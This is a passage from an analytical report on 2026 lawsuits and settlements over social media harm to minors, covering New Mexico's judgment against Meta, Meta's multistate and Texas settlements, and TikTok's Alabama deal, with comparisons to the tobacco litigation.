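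| Recommendations | No recommending minors' accounts to adults who are not connected to them | Any redesign of the algorithms |
| Age checks | Proof of age from accounts that Meta's software predicts belong to children under 13, and deletion of those that do not supply it within 30 days | Stricter checks, such as requiring young users to obtain identification |
| Private messages | No messages to minors from unconnected adults; Instagram must remain without end-to-end encryption | A ban on such encryption on Facebook |
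| Supervision | Reports by Meta to the court twice a year | An independent child safety monitor |

Meta must also stop its AI chatbots from having romantic or sexual conversations with minors. A person must review reports of new child sexual abuse images before Meta sends them on, because police had testified that most of Meta's reports were useless.

Several news accounts misdescribe the order. The $567 million is for reducing the harm, but PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) called it a fine. The article also listed "mandatory warnings" among the measures, although Biedscheid wrote that the information screens he required were not meant to frighten users or drive them away. Users under 18 will see a banner at least once a week with links to Meta's safety pages, and new users under 18 will also see daily advice on safe use for their first 30 days.

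### Why the judge stopped short

Biedscheid held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from the nuisance claim, because the claim concerned the platforms' design. But he cited Section 230 and the First Amendment as reasons not to order changes to infinite scroll, autoplay or the algorithms, since these determine how users see other people's posts. Notifications and like counts were further removed from the posts. Plaintiffs can therefore prove that a feature is harmful and still not persuade a judge to order changes to it.

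Biedscheid and Gonzalez Rogers disagree about which platform features count as design and which count as publishing. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Section 230 barred claims that the companies should have set default time limits or blocked use at night, while Biedscheid ordered Meta to limit minors' hours and silence their notifications overnight. New Mexico's courts do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit, so only the U.S. Supreme Court or Congress can settle the question for both courts.

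Biedscheid's other main reason was competition. Infinite scroll and autoplay are common across the industry, and Meta was the only defendant. American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more than Instagram, so strict limits on Meta alone could damage the company and send its users to those platforms. He concluded that rules for features used across the industry had to come from legislatures or the executive branch. COPPA was a further obstacle to age checks because it restricts collecting the data that Meta would need to estimate children's ages.

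The New Mexico First Judicial District Court largely adopted measures that Meta had proposed, some of which Meta had already introduced during the lawsuit. But the order prevents Meta from weakening those minimum protections for the next five years without the state's written agreement or the court's permission. Even the time limit is modest, since a teenager can spend three hours a day on Facebook and Instagram without reaching it. It would restrain the heaviest users, because the top 1 percent of New Mexico teenagers on Facebook spend nearly five hours a day on that app alone.

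Without a monitor, the state has to detect violations and take them to court. Meta says it will appeal, and the five-year period pauses during an appeal if the company posts a bond. Torrez said an appeal could take "months, if not years," according to KANW (2026). Cibola Citizen's *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Pay $942 Million, Overhaul Youth Protections* reported that he also complained that decades-old laws limited his office's power to protect children, and that he planned to ask for legislation on age verification and consumer protection.

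### School districts and the second Los Angeles case

School districts argue that the platforms have forced them to spend money on counseling and discipline and to lose teaching time. Like Mississippi in 1994, they are suing for their own losses. They face the same objection that defeated the union health funds, which is that such losses are too indirect.

*Social Media Cos. Must Face School In 1st Addiction MDL Trial* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers let the first such case, from a Kentucky district, go to trial in June 2026. She allowed six experts to testify about disruption and costs, despite objections from Meta, TikTok, Google and Snap. The case settled for a combined $27 million without a verdict. The payment suggests that the companies took the claim seriously, but it gives other districts no ruling to rely on.

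Meta's settlement with the states in August likewise ended the Oakland trial before a verdict. On October 30, Meta settled with the plaintiff in the second Los Angeles bellwether case during jury selection, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. Each settlement removed the chance of a larger verdict against Meta and an appeal that might have clarified the law.

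### The companies' papers as evidence for lawmakers

The New Mexico judgment quotes internal Meta research at length. In a 2019 test of how Instagram handled inappropriate contact with children, staff reported that 26 percent of the accounts recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. In a 2020 chat, an employee attributed 80 percent of violating contacts between adults and minors to the "People You May Know" feature. A 2020 presentation linked fewer notifications to fewer visits and less time on the app. In 2022, Meta researchers found that 18.3 percent of teenage Instagram users showed signs of problematic use.

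Like the research papers in Grady Carter's 1996 trial, these papers concern what the product does and what its maker knew. They are useful to a lawmaker deciding which features to regulate, but less useful for establishing how much harm those features cause. Cigarette companies' papers confirmed what independent scientists had already shown about cancer, whereas researchers still disagree about how much social media affects teenagers' mental health.

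The tobacco archive that grew out of the Minnesota case and the MSA is also far larger and easier to search than anything the 2026 verdicts created. Lawmakers can read the exhibits that lawyers chose and the passages that a judge quoted, but they often cannot check the surrounding files for evidence that supports or weakens them. Biedscheid did order Meta to keep its data library open to researchers, with university review boards deciding who qualifies. Independent studies of how the platforms work now could be more useful to lawmakers than old emails.

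A judge's findings can also influence legislation, as Judge Kessler's did with the Tobacco Control Act. Biedscheid's findings are the closest equivalent for social media, although an appeals court could still reject his legal conclusions or order a new trial. The New Mexico Department of Justice has already summarized both phases of the case for lawmakers in a briefing posted on the state legislature's website, which also explains how the complaint avoided Section 230.

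## Meta's settlement with the states, August 2026

Twenty days after Judge Biedscheid ruled for New Mexico, Meta settled with most of the other states. It agreed to pay them up to $17.1 billion over ten years and to restrict how teenagers use Facebook and Instagram. The settlement's default limit of two hours a day, or about 60 hours a month, is stricter than the 90 hours a month Biedscheid allowed. But a parent can lift the limit, and Meta still decides which posts teenagers see.

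### From the investigation to the judgment

In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta knew Instagram could damage teenagers' mental health and body image, especially among girls. Eight states, including California, Florida and Tennessee, then led a joint investigation, according to PBS. On October 24, 2023, a group of states sued Meta in federal court in California. *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), in which both sides asked the judge to approve their settlement, names 29 states as plaintiffs. The states accused Meta of violating state consumer-protection laws by misleading the public about the dangers of its platforms, and of violating COPPA by collecting data from children under 13. The settlement also resolves the cases that other states filed separately, according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice.

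The trial of the first four states' claims began in Oakland on August 18, 2026. In opening arguments, California's lawyer accused Meta of hooking young users, holding their attention, harvesting their data and hiding the harm (Fortune, 2026). Arturo Béjar, who had worked on child safety at Meta, testified in the first days, and the states expected to question Mark Zuckerberg later. The parties filed their settlement on August 26. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

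The two sides' talks began before the trial and lasted more than two years, but the trial probably hurried them. For *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*, Hendrix (2026) questioned three experts the day after the deal. One of them, Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, thought Meta had settled to spare Zuckerberg from testifying and to avoid a long trial.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered final judgment on the day the parties asked for it, according to MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026). Under the Ninth Circuit decisions cited in the joint motion, a judge should approve a consent judgment that is fair, reasonable and equitable and does not violate the law or public policy. The parties argued that theirs met this test because experienced lawyers had negotiated it at arm's length and its terms addressed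 the violations the states alleged. Neither side had a reason to argue the opposite. The test did not require Gonzalez Rogers to decide whether a legislature could impose the same terms on an unwilling company, so the First Amendment question Kosseff raised remains open.

The California Attorney General lists 51 participants: 47 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands. Texas made its own deal with Meta on the same day. New Mexico already had its judgment, and Florida, which had helped lead the investigation, stayed out because its attorney general thought the terms were not tough enough. DLN News (2026) counted 48 states because it included Texas.

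### What changes for teenagers

The main product terms apply to users under 18:

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours by default, unless a parent lifts the limit |
| Use at night | No access from midnight to 6 a.m. by default, unless a parent lifts the block |
| Notifications at night | Off by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Notifications during school | Off by default from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m., August 15 to June 15 |
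| Counts of likes and reactions | Hidden |
| Image filters that imitate cosmetic procedures | Banned |
| Feed | Meta must offer a version that does not use personal data to choose posts |
| Reports of harmful content | Meta must respond to 90 percent of teenagers' reports within six hours |

If rival platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block expands to cover 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

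On a school day, the two notification rules together silence the apps for 16 hours. They do not close the apps, so a student can still open Instagram in class and use up part of the two hours there. Notifications also stop two hours before the night block begins. Meta must add prompts, called "productive pauses," that suggest taking a break.

California's announcement calls the like-count rule a ban, but Bansal and Hendrix call it a default setting. The difference matters if teenagers can switch the counts back on.

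Most people leave default settings alone, which makes the time limits more effective and the chronological feed option less so. A teenager whose parents do nothing will have a two-hour limit but will also keep the personalized feed, because Meta only has to remind teenagers every 90 days that they can choose a chronological one. Alissa Cooper, who heads the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research center on technology policy, told Hendrix that very few users change this kind of setting. Meta has four months to introduce the chronological option, although it has offered one in the European Union for about two years.

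These limits all depend on Meta knowing who is under 18. Within a year the company must be able to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults, and must meet set thresholds for accuracy. It must also remove the accounts of children under 13.

The thresholds matter because software that estimates age will miss some teenagers and mistake some adults for teenagers. Suppose a platform has 10 million teenage users and 90 million adults, and its software misses 10 percent of the teenagers and misclassifies 5 percent of the adults. One million teenagers would escape the limits, and 4.5 million adults would have to prove their age or accept a two-hour cap. If the company adjusts the software to catch more teenagers, it will usually misclassify more adults. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, expects the settlement to test how well such systems work and how companies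 handle the people they misclassify.

Meta promised less on harmful content. It agreed to maintain, review and improve its existing safety measures for teenagers. Matthew Lawrence, a law professor on Hendrix's panel, pointed out that this part of the agreement consists largely of Meta's own statement that it already protects teenagers and will continue to. Meta also accepted a ban on misleading statements about its safety features, which gives the states a way to punish it if those claims prove false.

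### The auditor and the states' committee

Facebook's first privacy auditor missed the Cambridge Analytica leak, so it matters what the new auditor may examine and who is told the results.

A State Committee of up to six attorneys general's offices from both parties, serving in rotation, will oversee the settlement. The committee and Meta must agree on an independent auditor, who can see Meta's raw data, internal documents and communications, question its staff, and take concerns directly to the committee. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds, but it may ignore the auditor's other recommendations. The FTC's 2020 privacy order gives Meta less influence over its privacy assessor, since the agency can remove the assessor.

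The critics object mainly to what the auditor will measure. Lawrence understood the auditor's job as checking that Meta has introduced the time limits, age checks and other promised features. If so, an auditor could report full compliance even if teenagers felt just as unable to stop scrolling. Béjar wanted "effectiveness obligations," which would require Meta to show that its changes had produced different results. Haley Hinkle, a lawyer at Fairplay, expected more from the audits and said they would ensure that the protections "are actually effective."

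The text supports Lawrence's narrower reading, because it gives the auditor access to Meta's data to evaluate how the company carries out the terms. But Cooper noted that the committee and the auditor must agree on a work plan within 90 days, and that they can include measures of harm in it. She suggested asking users whether they sleep and concentrate better. The attorneys general on the committee will therefore largely decide whether the states learn if the settlement worked.

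The public may not learn it in either case. Jeff Allen, a cofounder of the nonprofit Integrity Institute, said the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents could not use them to judge, for example, how likely the apps are to put a child in contact with a predator. The MSA, by contrast, made the cigarette companies publish their documents online. On the day of the settlement, Meta said it would support an independent foundation for research on social media. Cooper could not find this promise in the agreement, and a state cannot enforce a promise that Meta made only in a blog post.

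Lawrence also doubted that six offices could supervise a company of Meta's size. He cited a 1994 recommendation by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. Under that recommendation, the government should rely on an industry's self-regulation only if the agency in charge has enough expertise to audit the arrangement itself. Lawrence would have preferred a well-funded agency with about a hundred people assigned to the work. The FDA has a similar arrangement for tobacco, funded by industry fees, while the attorneys general have to supervise Meta alongside their other cases.

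### Where the $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion come from

Meta's payments to the 51 participants have three parts:

| Part | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Ten guaranteed installments | $11.6 billion |
| A separate payment over Cambridge Analytica | $0.5 billion |
| **Guaranteed total** | **$12.1 billion** |
| Contingent payment, owed only if rivals accept comparable terms | $5 billion |
| **Maximum** | **$17.1 billion** |

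The split between the installments and the Cambridge Analytica payment is an estimate based on two participants' shares. California will receive $1.54 billion in ten annual installments of $153.6 million, and up to $2.2 billion with contingent payments, according to PPC Land (2026). The District of Columbia will receive between $90,395,940 and $129,356,762, according to the D.C. attorney general's announcement, as copied by the neighborhood website Congress Heights on the Rise in *Meta Will Pay Up to $17.1 Billion for Exploiting Kids* (2026). In both places the contingent part equals 43.1 percent of the guaranteed installments. If the same ratio holds everywhere, $5 billion in contingent payments implies about $11.6 billion in installments, which leaves roughly $0.5 billion for the Cambridge Analytica payment.

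Some headlines gave a total of $18 billion. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) attributes all of that money to the states' coalition, but the total includes the separate deal with Texas, as AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) makes clear.

The full $17.1 billion equals about 26 days of Meta's advertising revenue at the rate of the second quarter of 2026, and the guaranteed $12.1 billion equals about 19 days. Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019, which critics called too small, also equaled 26 days of sales. Even the largest possible payment is therefore no bigger than that fine relative to the company's size.

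Meta also has much longer to pay. One guaranteed installment, about $1.16 billion, is roughly 0.5 percent of a year's advertising revenue. With the contingent money included and spread evenly over ten years, the yearly cost would be about 0.7 percent, which Fortune rounded up to a "1% tax" in its headline. The Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group that campaigns against commercial surveillance, put the yearly cost at roughly ten days' profit. If Meta can earn 8 percent a year on its money, the ten guaranteed installments cost it about $8.7 billion in 2026 terms.

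Tax deductions could further reduce Meta's cost. The states must report at least half of the money to the tax authorities as restitution and remediation, which companies can generally deduct under federal law, unlike penalties. If half of the guaranteed money qualified, Meta would save about $1.3 billion at the 21 percent corporate tax rate.

The states accepted far less than the roughly $200 billion in penalties that the four states on trial had sought. New Mexico, which went to judgment, won $942 million, or about $440 for each of its roughly 2.1 million residents. California's guaranteed share comes to about $39 a resident. But New Mexico could lose some or all of its award on appeal, a risk California avoided by settling.

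### Texas's separate deal

Texas will receive more than $1 billion, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. The Texas terms resemble the other states'. Meta will apply stricter age checks and a two-hour daily limit, and will restrict notifications during school hours. Young Texans can choose a chronological feed, and their parents can make it the default, according to Axios' *Texas gets $1 billion in landmark Meta settlement* (2026). The feed option addresses part of the critics' objection to the national settlement, but only for families that use it.

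### How the money can be spent

States put most of their tobacco settlement money toward their budgets and other purposes unrelated to smoking, partly because the MSA did not specify how to spend it. Meta's settlement lists suitable uses, such as after-school programs, youth mental health services and the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, but a state may spend its share in any way its own law allows.

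Lawrence compared this with the tobacco money. Judge Biedscheid's order for New Mexico allowed no such freedom. California says the settlement earmarks a significant part of its share for preventing or treating harm to young people from social media. Its legislature and governor will decide how to spend the money, and their successors will make the same decision each year until the installments end.

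The installments give states a financial interest in Meta, but a weaker one than the MSA gave them in cigarette companies. Tobacco payments fall when people buy fewer cigarettes, but Meta owes the guaranteed installments however much time teenagers spend on Instagram. A state that passes a law reducing teenagers' use would therefore lose money only if Meta could not pay.

### The payment that depends on rivals

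The contingent $5 billion is the most unusual part of the settlement, and early accounts of it disagreed. The condition has three elements:

- Snap, TikTok and YouTube must all come under obligations substantively equivalent to Meta's on time limits, night use, age checks and auditing.
- The most profitable of those rivals must also make comparable payments.
- The states apply the test separately in each state, so a deal that covers Ohio does not release money for Oregon.

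Axios reported that TikTok and YouTube would have to pay about $5 billion each, while PBS reported that they would split that amount. Cooper did not mention these payments. She suggested that if a single state passed a law imposing the limits on every platform, Meta would owe the whole $5 billion to states across the country. Such a law would not be enough, because it would apply only in that state and would not by itself make a rival pay. The condition therefore gives attorneys general a reason to bring more lawsuits, but legislatures much less reason to pass statutes.

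Under the MSA, a state that failed to pass and enforce an escrow law could lose its payments from the cigarette companies, whereas a state that does nothing under Meta's settlement keeps its guaranteed money and misses only the extra payments.

The District of Columbia's share illustrates how much is at stake. Its ten guaranteed installments are worth about $9.04 million each:

| | Rivals never meet the test in D.C. | Rivals meet it in the fourth year |
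|---|---|---|
| First four installments | $36.2 million | $36.2 million |
| Last six installments | $54.2 million | $54.2 million |
| Contingent payment | Nothing | Up to $39.0 million |
| Total | $90.4 million | Up to $129.4 million |

If every state except the District met the test, the District would still receive only $90.4 million.

Any one of the three rivals can block the extra payment by refusing to accept the limits. Cooper compared their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by holding out even though all would do better by cooperating. If teenagers leave Instagram after two hours, they may move to a rival without a limit. She doubted that all three would agree voluntarily.

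Meta's own interest is mixed. It would owe up to $5 billion more and have to limit teenagers to one hour a day, but its competitors would face the same limit and some would also have to pay. Fortune called the deal "a play to box in TikTok and YouTube" in a headline. Jain thought the clause also suited the attorneys general. They had sued only Meta because they considered their evidence against it the strongest, and the clause gave them a way to extend the protections to companies they had not sued.

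The clause also covers newcomers. As Hendrix recalled the terms, a new platform counts once it has more than five million users who spend at least half an hour a day on it for four months. The states would then have to reassess whether the whole industry still meets the test. Lawrence worried that this could burden a start-up trying to build a less addictive social network, since it would have to pay for the same age checks and audits as Meta. The rule could then protect the largest companies from competition, although it was meant to restrain them.

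### The end date, and Meta's right to fight new laws

Meta's obligations are temporary, so the agreement will not protect children who reach Instagram's minimum age after the obligations end. But most of the MSA's marketing limits have no end date.

Meta gave up its right to challenge the agreement but kept the right to challenge any law. It can therefore hide "like" counts from California teenagers under the settlement while asking a court to strike down a California statute that requires the same thing. The cigarette companies conceded more in 1998, when they also promised not to oppose certain kinds of state tobacco laws. If Meta's settlement expires before a legislature has passed a law that survives in court, the company can restore its old settings.

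### What the critics wanted

The most common criticism is that the settlement does not change the feed's algorithm. Cooper described the algorithm as the engine of the product, because Meta tunes it to hold attention and sell advertising. She argued that teenagers will see the same material as before during the hours they are allowed. Peter Chapman of the Knight-Georgetown Institute praised the default time limits but objected that teenagers and parents still have to seek out a safer feed, which few of them do. The agreement also allows infinite scroll and autoplay. The European Commission has gone further, concluding in preliminary findings under the Digital Services Act that platforms need to change features like these to reduce the risk to users.

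This criticism is accurate, but a trial might not have produced a better result. Gonzalez Rogers had ruled out claims over endless feeds and engagement algorithms, and Biedscheid refused to order changes to those features even after a full trial.

Lawrence objected that the settlement contains no *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to users. It gives Meta a list of tasks instead. Meta could introduce a new feature that made teenagers scroll more compulsively without breaching the settlement, so long as the two-hour limit and the other controls stayed in place. A duty of care would cover the new feature as well. Lawrence compared Meta to American health insurers, which federal law often protects from an ordinary duty of care when they decide what to cover. The insurers follow many procedural rules but still have a financial reason to deny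 coverage.

Jain objected to the reliance on parents. She said that companies have long preferred to make parents responsible for children's safety online, and that parental controls have not worked well. The default limits partly address this objection because they stay in place unless a parent removes them, which protects children whose parents pay little attention. But a teenager may still persuade a parent to lift them.

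New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said the deal left out protections his state had won at trial, according to Fortune's *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (2026). AI chatbots are the clearest example. Biedscheid's order limits what they may say to minors, but the national settlement, as Cooper noted, does not cover them.

### Would a statute have done better?

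Outside experts, not the attorneys general, have argued in the settlement's defense that no legislature could have obtained as much. Jain, one of the settlement's critics, told Hendrix that this was because technology companies challenge almost every child safety law under the First Amendment. The companies argue that rules about likes, beauty filters or algorithms regulate speech, and that a law requiring them to publish safety assessments forces them to speak. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* similarly describes the deal as a framework that lawmakers had long wanted but could not require.

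Lawrence accepted only part of this. He thought legislatures could probably have imposed the time limits themselves, because the limits restrict when and how long teenagers use an app, not what they see on it. The provisions on harmful content are the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, and in those Meta mostly promised to continue what it was already doing. If he is right, the states won real concessions mainly where a statute might also have succeeded.

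The like counts better support the defenders' case, because a federal appeals court had blocked California's own restriction on them. But Jain also pointed to recent decisions in which courts had not treated design rules as limits on speech, so the states may have underestimated what a well-drafted law could do. Cooper's institute has written a model bill that would require companies to change what their feed algorithms optimize for but let them decide how to serve users' long-term interests.

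The other argument for settling is that Meta could have appealed a loss to the Supreme Court, which has never approved the theory behind design claims. A ruling for Meta there would have ended the states' case and thousands of others. Lawrence called this a good reason for a cautious lawyer to accept the deal, although he also called the deal a "Trojan horse" that might steer the country toward letting the industry regulate itself.

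The Wisconsin Department of Justice called the settlement a "down payment" toward safer social media across the industry. The settlement has immediate benefits for younger users. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance, a youth advocacy group, said young people had asked for years to be able to turn off algorithmic feeds, silence notifications and hide like counts.

### What it means for other lawsuits

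Thousands of individuals and school districts can continue their cases. The MSA also left individual smokers free to sue, but its release extended to cities and counties, whereas Meta's settlement leaves the school districts' claims intact. Jain saw the continuing cases as a difference from tobacco, but that applies only to the public bodies.

Lawrence expected the settlement to help those plaintiffs. Biedscheid had refused to order some changes partly because they would have put Meta at a competitive disadvantage. Meta will find that argument harder to make after accepting a two-hour limit that does not bind its competitors. It will also struggle to convince a judge that age checks or night blocks are impossible once it operates them in 47 states.

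The settlement could also help Meta. Lawrence predicted that in a few years the company will answer new claims by saying that it met its duties under the settlement. No court would have to accept this, but a jury might find it persuasive, much as juries once gave weight to the warning labels on cigarette packs. The states' minimum protections could then come to look like everything a responsible company should do.

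### The first hundred days

Most of the deadlines run from August 26, 2026, the day of the judgment:

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| September 26, 2026 | First installment |
| Late November 2026 | Work plan for the audit |
| Late December 2026 | Option of a non-personalized feed |
| January 15, 2027 | Second installment, and then one each January |
| August 2027 | Age checks that meet the accuracy thresholds |
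| January 15, 2035 | Last installment |

Meta must pay a state its first installment within 30 days after a court enters that state's own consent judgment, so states that had sued in their own courts could be paid later than the plaintiffs in Oakland. States with an early judgment stood to receive two installments within five months of the settlement. Those installments would total about $2.3 billion if every state qualified.

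By early December 2026, the deadlines for the feed option and the age checks had not passed, so it was too soon to measure any effect on teenagers. The time limits will do little until Meta can reliably identify users under 18, which it has until August 2027 to do. Terms for Meta's rivals had already begun to emerge in September 2026, when TikTok settled with Alabama.

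## TikTok's settlement with Alabama, September 2026

Alabama joined Meta's settlement in August 2026 while preparing to take TikTok to trial over similar claims. The trial was due to open in Montgomery on Monday, September 28, and no state had yet put a case against TikTok to a jury. TikTok settled on Friday, September 25. Everett (2026), in *AG Steve Marshall claims third Big Tech scalp of 2026*, reported that the company has settled every case picked for trial against it, including those brought by five young people and a Kentucky school district.

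The deal ended a lawsuit Alabama filed against TikTok and ByteDance in April 2025. The state mainly objected to TikTok's algorithm, which selects videos to suit each user, and argued that the company knew it was harming children. The complaint by the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2025) also accused TikTok of misleading parents. To get a 12+ rating in Apple's app store, TikTok had described its sexual content and drug references as infrequent or mild, but the state alleged that young users often saw intense forms of both. By settling, Alabama gave up the chance to prove these claims in public, and TikTok avoided a verdict that other states could have cited against it.

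### What TikTok agreed to do

The terms apply to teenagers in Alabama. TikTok must limit them to two hours a day, shut them out from midnight to 6 a.m., and restrict messages and notifications overnight and during school hours. It must prompt them to take a "productive pause" after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again after 60 and 90 minutes. It must also ban cosmetic filters, strengthen its age checks, make teenagers' accounts private by default, and make it harder for adults to find and message minors. Parents can shorten the two-hour limit and will be notified of suspicious contact.

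Everett described these terms as matching Meta's "almost line for line." Daphne Keller, a scholar of internet law, found in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (2026) that some passages use the same words as Meta's agreement, but she judged TikTok's product commitments "pretty weak" by comparison. Both descriptions can be right, because the hours and pauses are the same, but a two-hour limit does little if the company has only a loose duty to find out which users are teenagers.

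According to Everett, TikTok must give teenagers a non-personalized feed by default, but ABC News' *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (2026) describes it as an option that teenagers can select, as in Meta's agreement. The second account is more likely, because a non-personalized default would be stricter than anything Meta accepted, which would be hard to reconcile with Keller's verdict. If so, the algorithm at the center of Alabama's lawsuit will keep selecting videos for teenagers unless they switch it off.

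Few people outside the case could easily check any of this. Keller noted that the settlement was filed at 4:30 on a Friday afternoon and that the official copy could not be searched. She published a searchable version with notes.

### What Alabama is paid, and when

News reports gave the guaranteed payment as $100 million, which is the amount for restitution and remediation. Keller says TikTok will pay $116.2 million up front and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with the company. Her figures add up to the $300 million maximum that the attorney general's office announced.

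| | Meta's payments to Alabama | TikTok's payments to Alabama |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed | $117.3 million in ten installments, ending in 2035 | $116.2 million up front |
| Contingent | About $50.6 million | $183.8 million |
| What triggers the contingent part | Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept terms like Meta's | Enough other states settle with TikTok within a set period |
| Maximum | About $168 million | $300 million |

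TikTok and Meta guaranteed Alabama almost equal sums, but TikTok pays much sooner. At an 8 percent return, Meta's installments are worth about $88 million today, so TikTok's up-front payment is worth about a third more. Half of the $468 million that Alabama could collect from the two companies depends on what other parties sign.

ABC News and Keller agree that TikTok's extra payment depends on other states settling with the company. Everett instead said it depends on the same restrictions being adopted across the industry, which is Meta's condition. In the statement quoted in CBS News' *TikTok settles Alabama lawsuit over youth safety concerns*, the attorney general mentioned only "certain conditions."

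Alabama can try to earn Meta's extra money itself, by suing or negotiating with Meta's rivals. It can earn TikTok's extra money only if other states' attorneys general decide to settle their own cases against TikTok, which Alabama can encourage but has no authority to require.

TikTok is unlikely to pay every state at Alabama's rate. Alabama receives about 1 percent of the installments that Meta guaranteed to the 51 participants in its settlement. If TikTok paid all of them in the same proportion, the up-front payments would total about $11.5 billion, and payments on the scale of Alabama's $300 million would total about $30 billion, close to the $33 billion in annual revenue that Fairplay attributed to TikTok. Alabama therefore seems to have received a premium for settling first, and states that settle later should expect less.

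Katherine Robertson, the chief counsel who ran the case, told Everett that the money would probably go into Alabama's general fund, but that her office hoped to persuade legislators to spend it on young people. In April 2026 the office had directed its entire $12.2 million settlement with the gaming platform Roblox to police officers in schools.

### How the two agreements interact

Under Meta's settlement, as Bansal and Hendrix describe it, a state that settles comparable claims with another platform on terms more favorable to that platform must adjust its deal with Meta to match. A similar clause in Mississippi's 1997 tobacco settlement protected the state rather than the companies.

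Alabama has now signed agreements with both Meta and TikTok. If TikTok's terms are looser, as Keller thinks, Meta can argue for loosening its own obligations in the state. It could not use TikTok's deal to relax the daily limit or the night hours, which are the same in both agreements. It would have to show that TikTok has easier terms on less visible points that determine how well those limits work, such as the standard for age checks.

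The outcome would also depend on whether the agreements are compared term by term or as a whole. In a term-by-term comparison, Meta can ask for each of TikTok's easier terms while ignoring the stricter ones. If the whole bargain counts, Alabama can answer that TikTok is paying more, and sooner, in exchange for lighter duties. Either way, any change would apply only to Alabama, because the clause adjusts the deal of the state that gave the better terms. Other states would face the same problem if they accepted TikTok's terms as a template.

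The clause can also make the rules stricter. If Meta accepts tougher terms with any state, every state in the settlement gets them within 30 days.

TikTok's agreement could also count toward the $50.6 million that Meta would owe Alabama if its rivals came under equivalent obligations. Meta's settlement allows three ways of meeting that condition: a settlement or similar commitment, a state or federal law, or voluntary compliance that someone has verified. TikTok's deal is of the first kind, but it has to pass several tests:

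- **Strictness.** TikTok's duties must be substantively equivalent to Meta's, and Keller's comparison makes that doubtful.
- **The daily limit.** According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Meta says its rivals must adopt a one-hour limit. TikTok's limit in Alabama is two hours. It would fall short on that reading, unless it also drops to one hour once the other platforms join, as Meta's does.
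- **Payment.** ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture* reports a separate payment test for rivals with annual profits above $10 billion. YouTube's owner, Google, is far above that line and Snap is far below it. TikTok's position may depend on whether the test counts ByteDance's profits or only those of the American business, in which ByteDance now holds a minority stake.

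Even if TikTok passes, Alabama receives nothing extra until Snap and YouTube are bound too.

Under these rules, Alabama benefits if TikTok's terms are equivalent to Meta's, because it moves closer to the $50.6 million and keeps Meta's limits intact. If they are not equivalent, Meta saves money and may also win easier terms. So although Meta has publicly urged TikTok to adopt the same terms, it has a financial reason to deny that TikTok has done so.

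Meta's settlement runs for ten years, but Platformer reported that the two-hour limit and the block on overnight notifications will lapse after five unless YouTube and TikTok adopt the same restrictions. A weak agreement with TikTok could therefore halve the time these restrictions protect teenagers on Instagram.

### The objection to paying states for other parties' deals

Keller calls Meta's contingent payment "a bounty to impose specific rules on its competitors" and says she has found no precedent for it. The money goes to states, not officials, but attorneys general decide whom to sue and what to demand, and voters can reward them for large settlements. When Alabama negotiated with TikTok in September, Meta had already promised the state $50.6 million if TikTok and two other companies accepted particular terms. That probably helps explain why parts of the Meta and TikTok agreements are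 identical.

The MSA is a closer precedent than Keller allows, because it tied states' payments to their escrow statutes. But legislatures passed those statutes openly, whereas an attorney general can settle with a rival on Meta's terms without a vote. Keller points out that the users affected, including children, have no real chance to object.

TikTok's clause is harder to defend because it gives Alabama a financial interest in other states ending their cases quickly, even on weak terms. Ohio's attorney general, for example, might ask Alabama's lawyers whether their evidence against TikTok would persuade a jury. If they encouraged Ohio to go to trial, it would be less likely that enough states would settle in time, and Alabama could lose $183.8 million. In the tobacco cases, by contrast, Liggett's and Minnesota's early settlements gave other plaintiffs evidence.

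The main answer to the objection is that limits on one platform do little if teenagers can move to another. C.J. Mahoney, Meta's chief legal officer, told Fortune (2026) that "this framework will only work if all our peers join us." Meta has an interest in saying so, since matching terms would end its disadvantage as the only company with the limits, as Clay Calvert noted for AEI. But Judge Biedscheid, who had no stake, shared that concern in New Mexico. Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta employee who now campaigns for children's safety online, told Bansal and Hendrix that the clause gives Meta leverage over its competitors and could produce something close to a national baseline.

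Alabama sued TikTok 16 months before Meta promised any money, so Meta's promise could not have prompted the lawsuit. It could at most have affected the terms of the settlement.

This answer works better for Meta's clause than for TikTok's. Meta cannot make YouTube limit teenagers' hours, so it needs someone else to act. TikTok could give teenagers in all fifty states the Alabama protections without anyone's permission or a payment to Alabama, though it cannot end the other states' lawsuits on its own. The best defense of its clause is that the first state to settle usually has to bargain without knowing what others will get, and a later payment makes up for that. Mississippi's clause served the same purpose, but it provided for payment only if another state got better terms, whereas Alabama can be paid even if every other state gets worse ones.

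Uniform rules also do not require cash incentives for states. Meta's settlement already includes an incentive that involves no money, since the limits on Meta tighten when its rivals join. The companies could have paid the contingent sums into an independent fund for young people's mental health, which would have given the attorneys general less budgetary reason to prefer one outcome.

### Other states and other platforms

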